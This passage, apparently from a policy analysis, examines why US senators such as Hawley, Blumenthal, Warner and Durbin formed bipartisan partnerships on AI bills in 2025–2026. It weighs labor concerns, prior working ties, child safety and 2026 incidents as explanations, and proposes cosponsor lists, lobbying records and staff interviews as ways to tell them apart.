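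After the new Democratic majority takes over in January, Blumenthal may have to choose between working with Hawley, who has been a loyal partner, and working with Cruz. Cruz told AP that he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. If he is willing to bargain, Democrats may decide that he can bring more Republican votes than Hawley can.

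### Did labor and safety bring the senators together?

The evidence that combining labor and safety created these partnerships is weak, because both main pairs had worked together before. Hawley and Warner worked on a data bill in 2019, and Hawley and Blumenthal published their framework in 2023. Hawley's office presented the latter two senators' July 2025 bill on personal data as a continuation of their earlier work. Senators who already trust each other, and whose staffs know how to write bills together, are likely to collaborate again on other subjects.

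Distrust of large technology companies explains more of Hawley's choices. On August 4, 2026, he held a hearing on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to estimate the most each customer will pay. His witnesses included Owens, an antitrust advocate, and Hillary Caron of the United Food and Commercial Workers. Kuttner quotes Hawley as saying the practice combined "spying on people, ripping them off, and taking away jobs". Hawley found common ground with a union and the progressive left by attacking corporate power, partly over jobs. Frontier AI safety was not part of that alliance.

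Child safety probably explains why more senators joined the partnerships when they did. Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on the same day as the Risk Evaluation Act, and the Congressional Record on GovInfo lists them consecutively, as S. 2937 and S. 2938. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin said the parties had "struck a remarkable bipartisan note in protecting children online". But child safety cannot easily explain the Job Impacts Act, which has nothing to do with children.

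The partnerships began before the incidents of 2026, but the incidents are a good explanation for the new activity in September, including the Hawley-Murphy bill, which deals directly with hacking by AI agents. Solender pointed out that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises. He cited the Congress that passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the January 6 attack.

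Still, the labor concern may have mattered in smaller ways. Without it, Hawley and Warner would have had no reason to write a layoff bill. Hawley also argued for layoff reports and inspections in the same speech before he introduced either bill, so pairing them may have shaped his agenda even if it did not persuade other senators. Blackburn's support for both bills is consistent with this account, but equally consistent with her wish to collect popular AI proposals in one draft.

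Dated cosponsor lists could help distinguish between these explanations. If the incidents mattered most, the Risk Evaluation Act should have gained sponsors after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, beyond the two it had on June 22. If the combination of labor and safety mattered, senators who joined one of Hawley's bills should have become more likely to join the other, particularly if they had not worked with him before. If old ties mattered most, new sponsors should mainly be senators who had already written bills with him.

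Lobbying records would also help, because they could show whether unions and safety groups approached the same senators about the same bills. Interviews with the staff who wrote the Risk Evaluation Act could explain why they included labor markets. The sponsors could provide the clearest evidence by reintroducing the bill in 2027 without its labor clause. If the same supporters backed it, the clause had probably done little to attract support.
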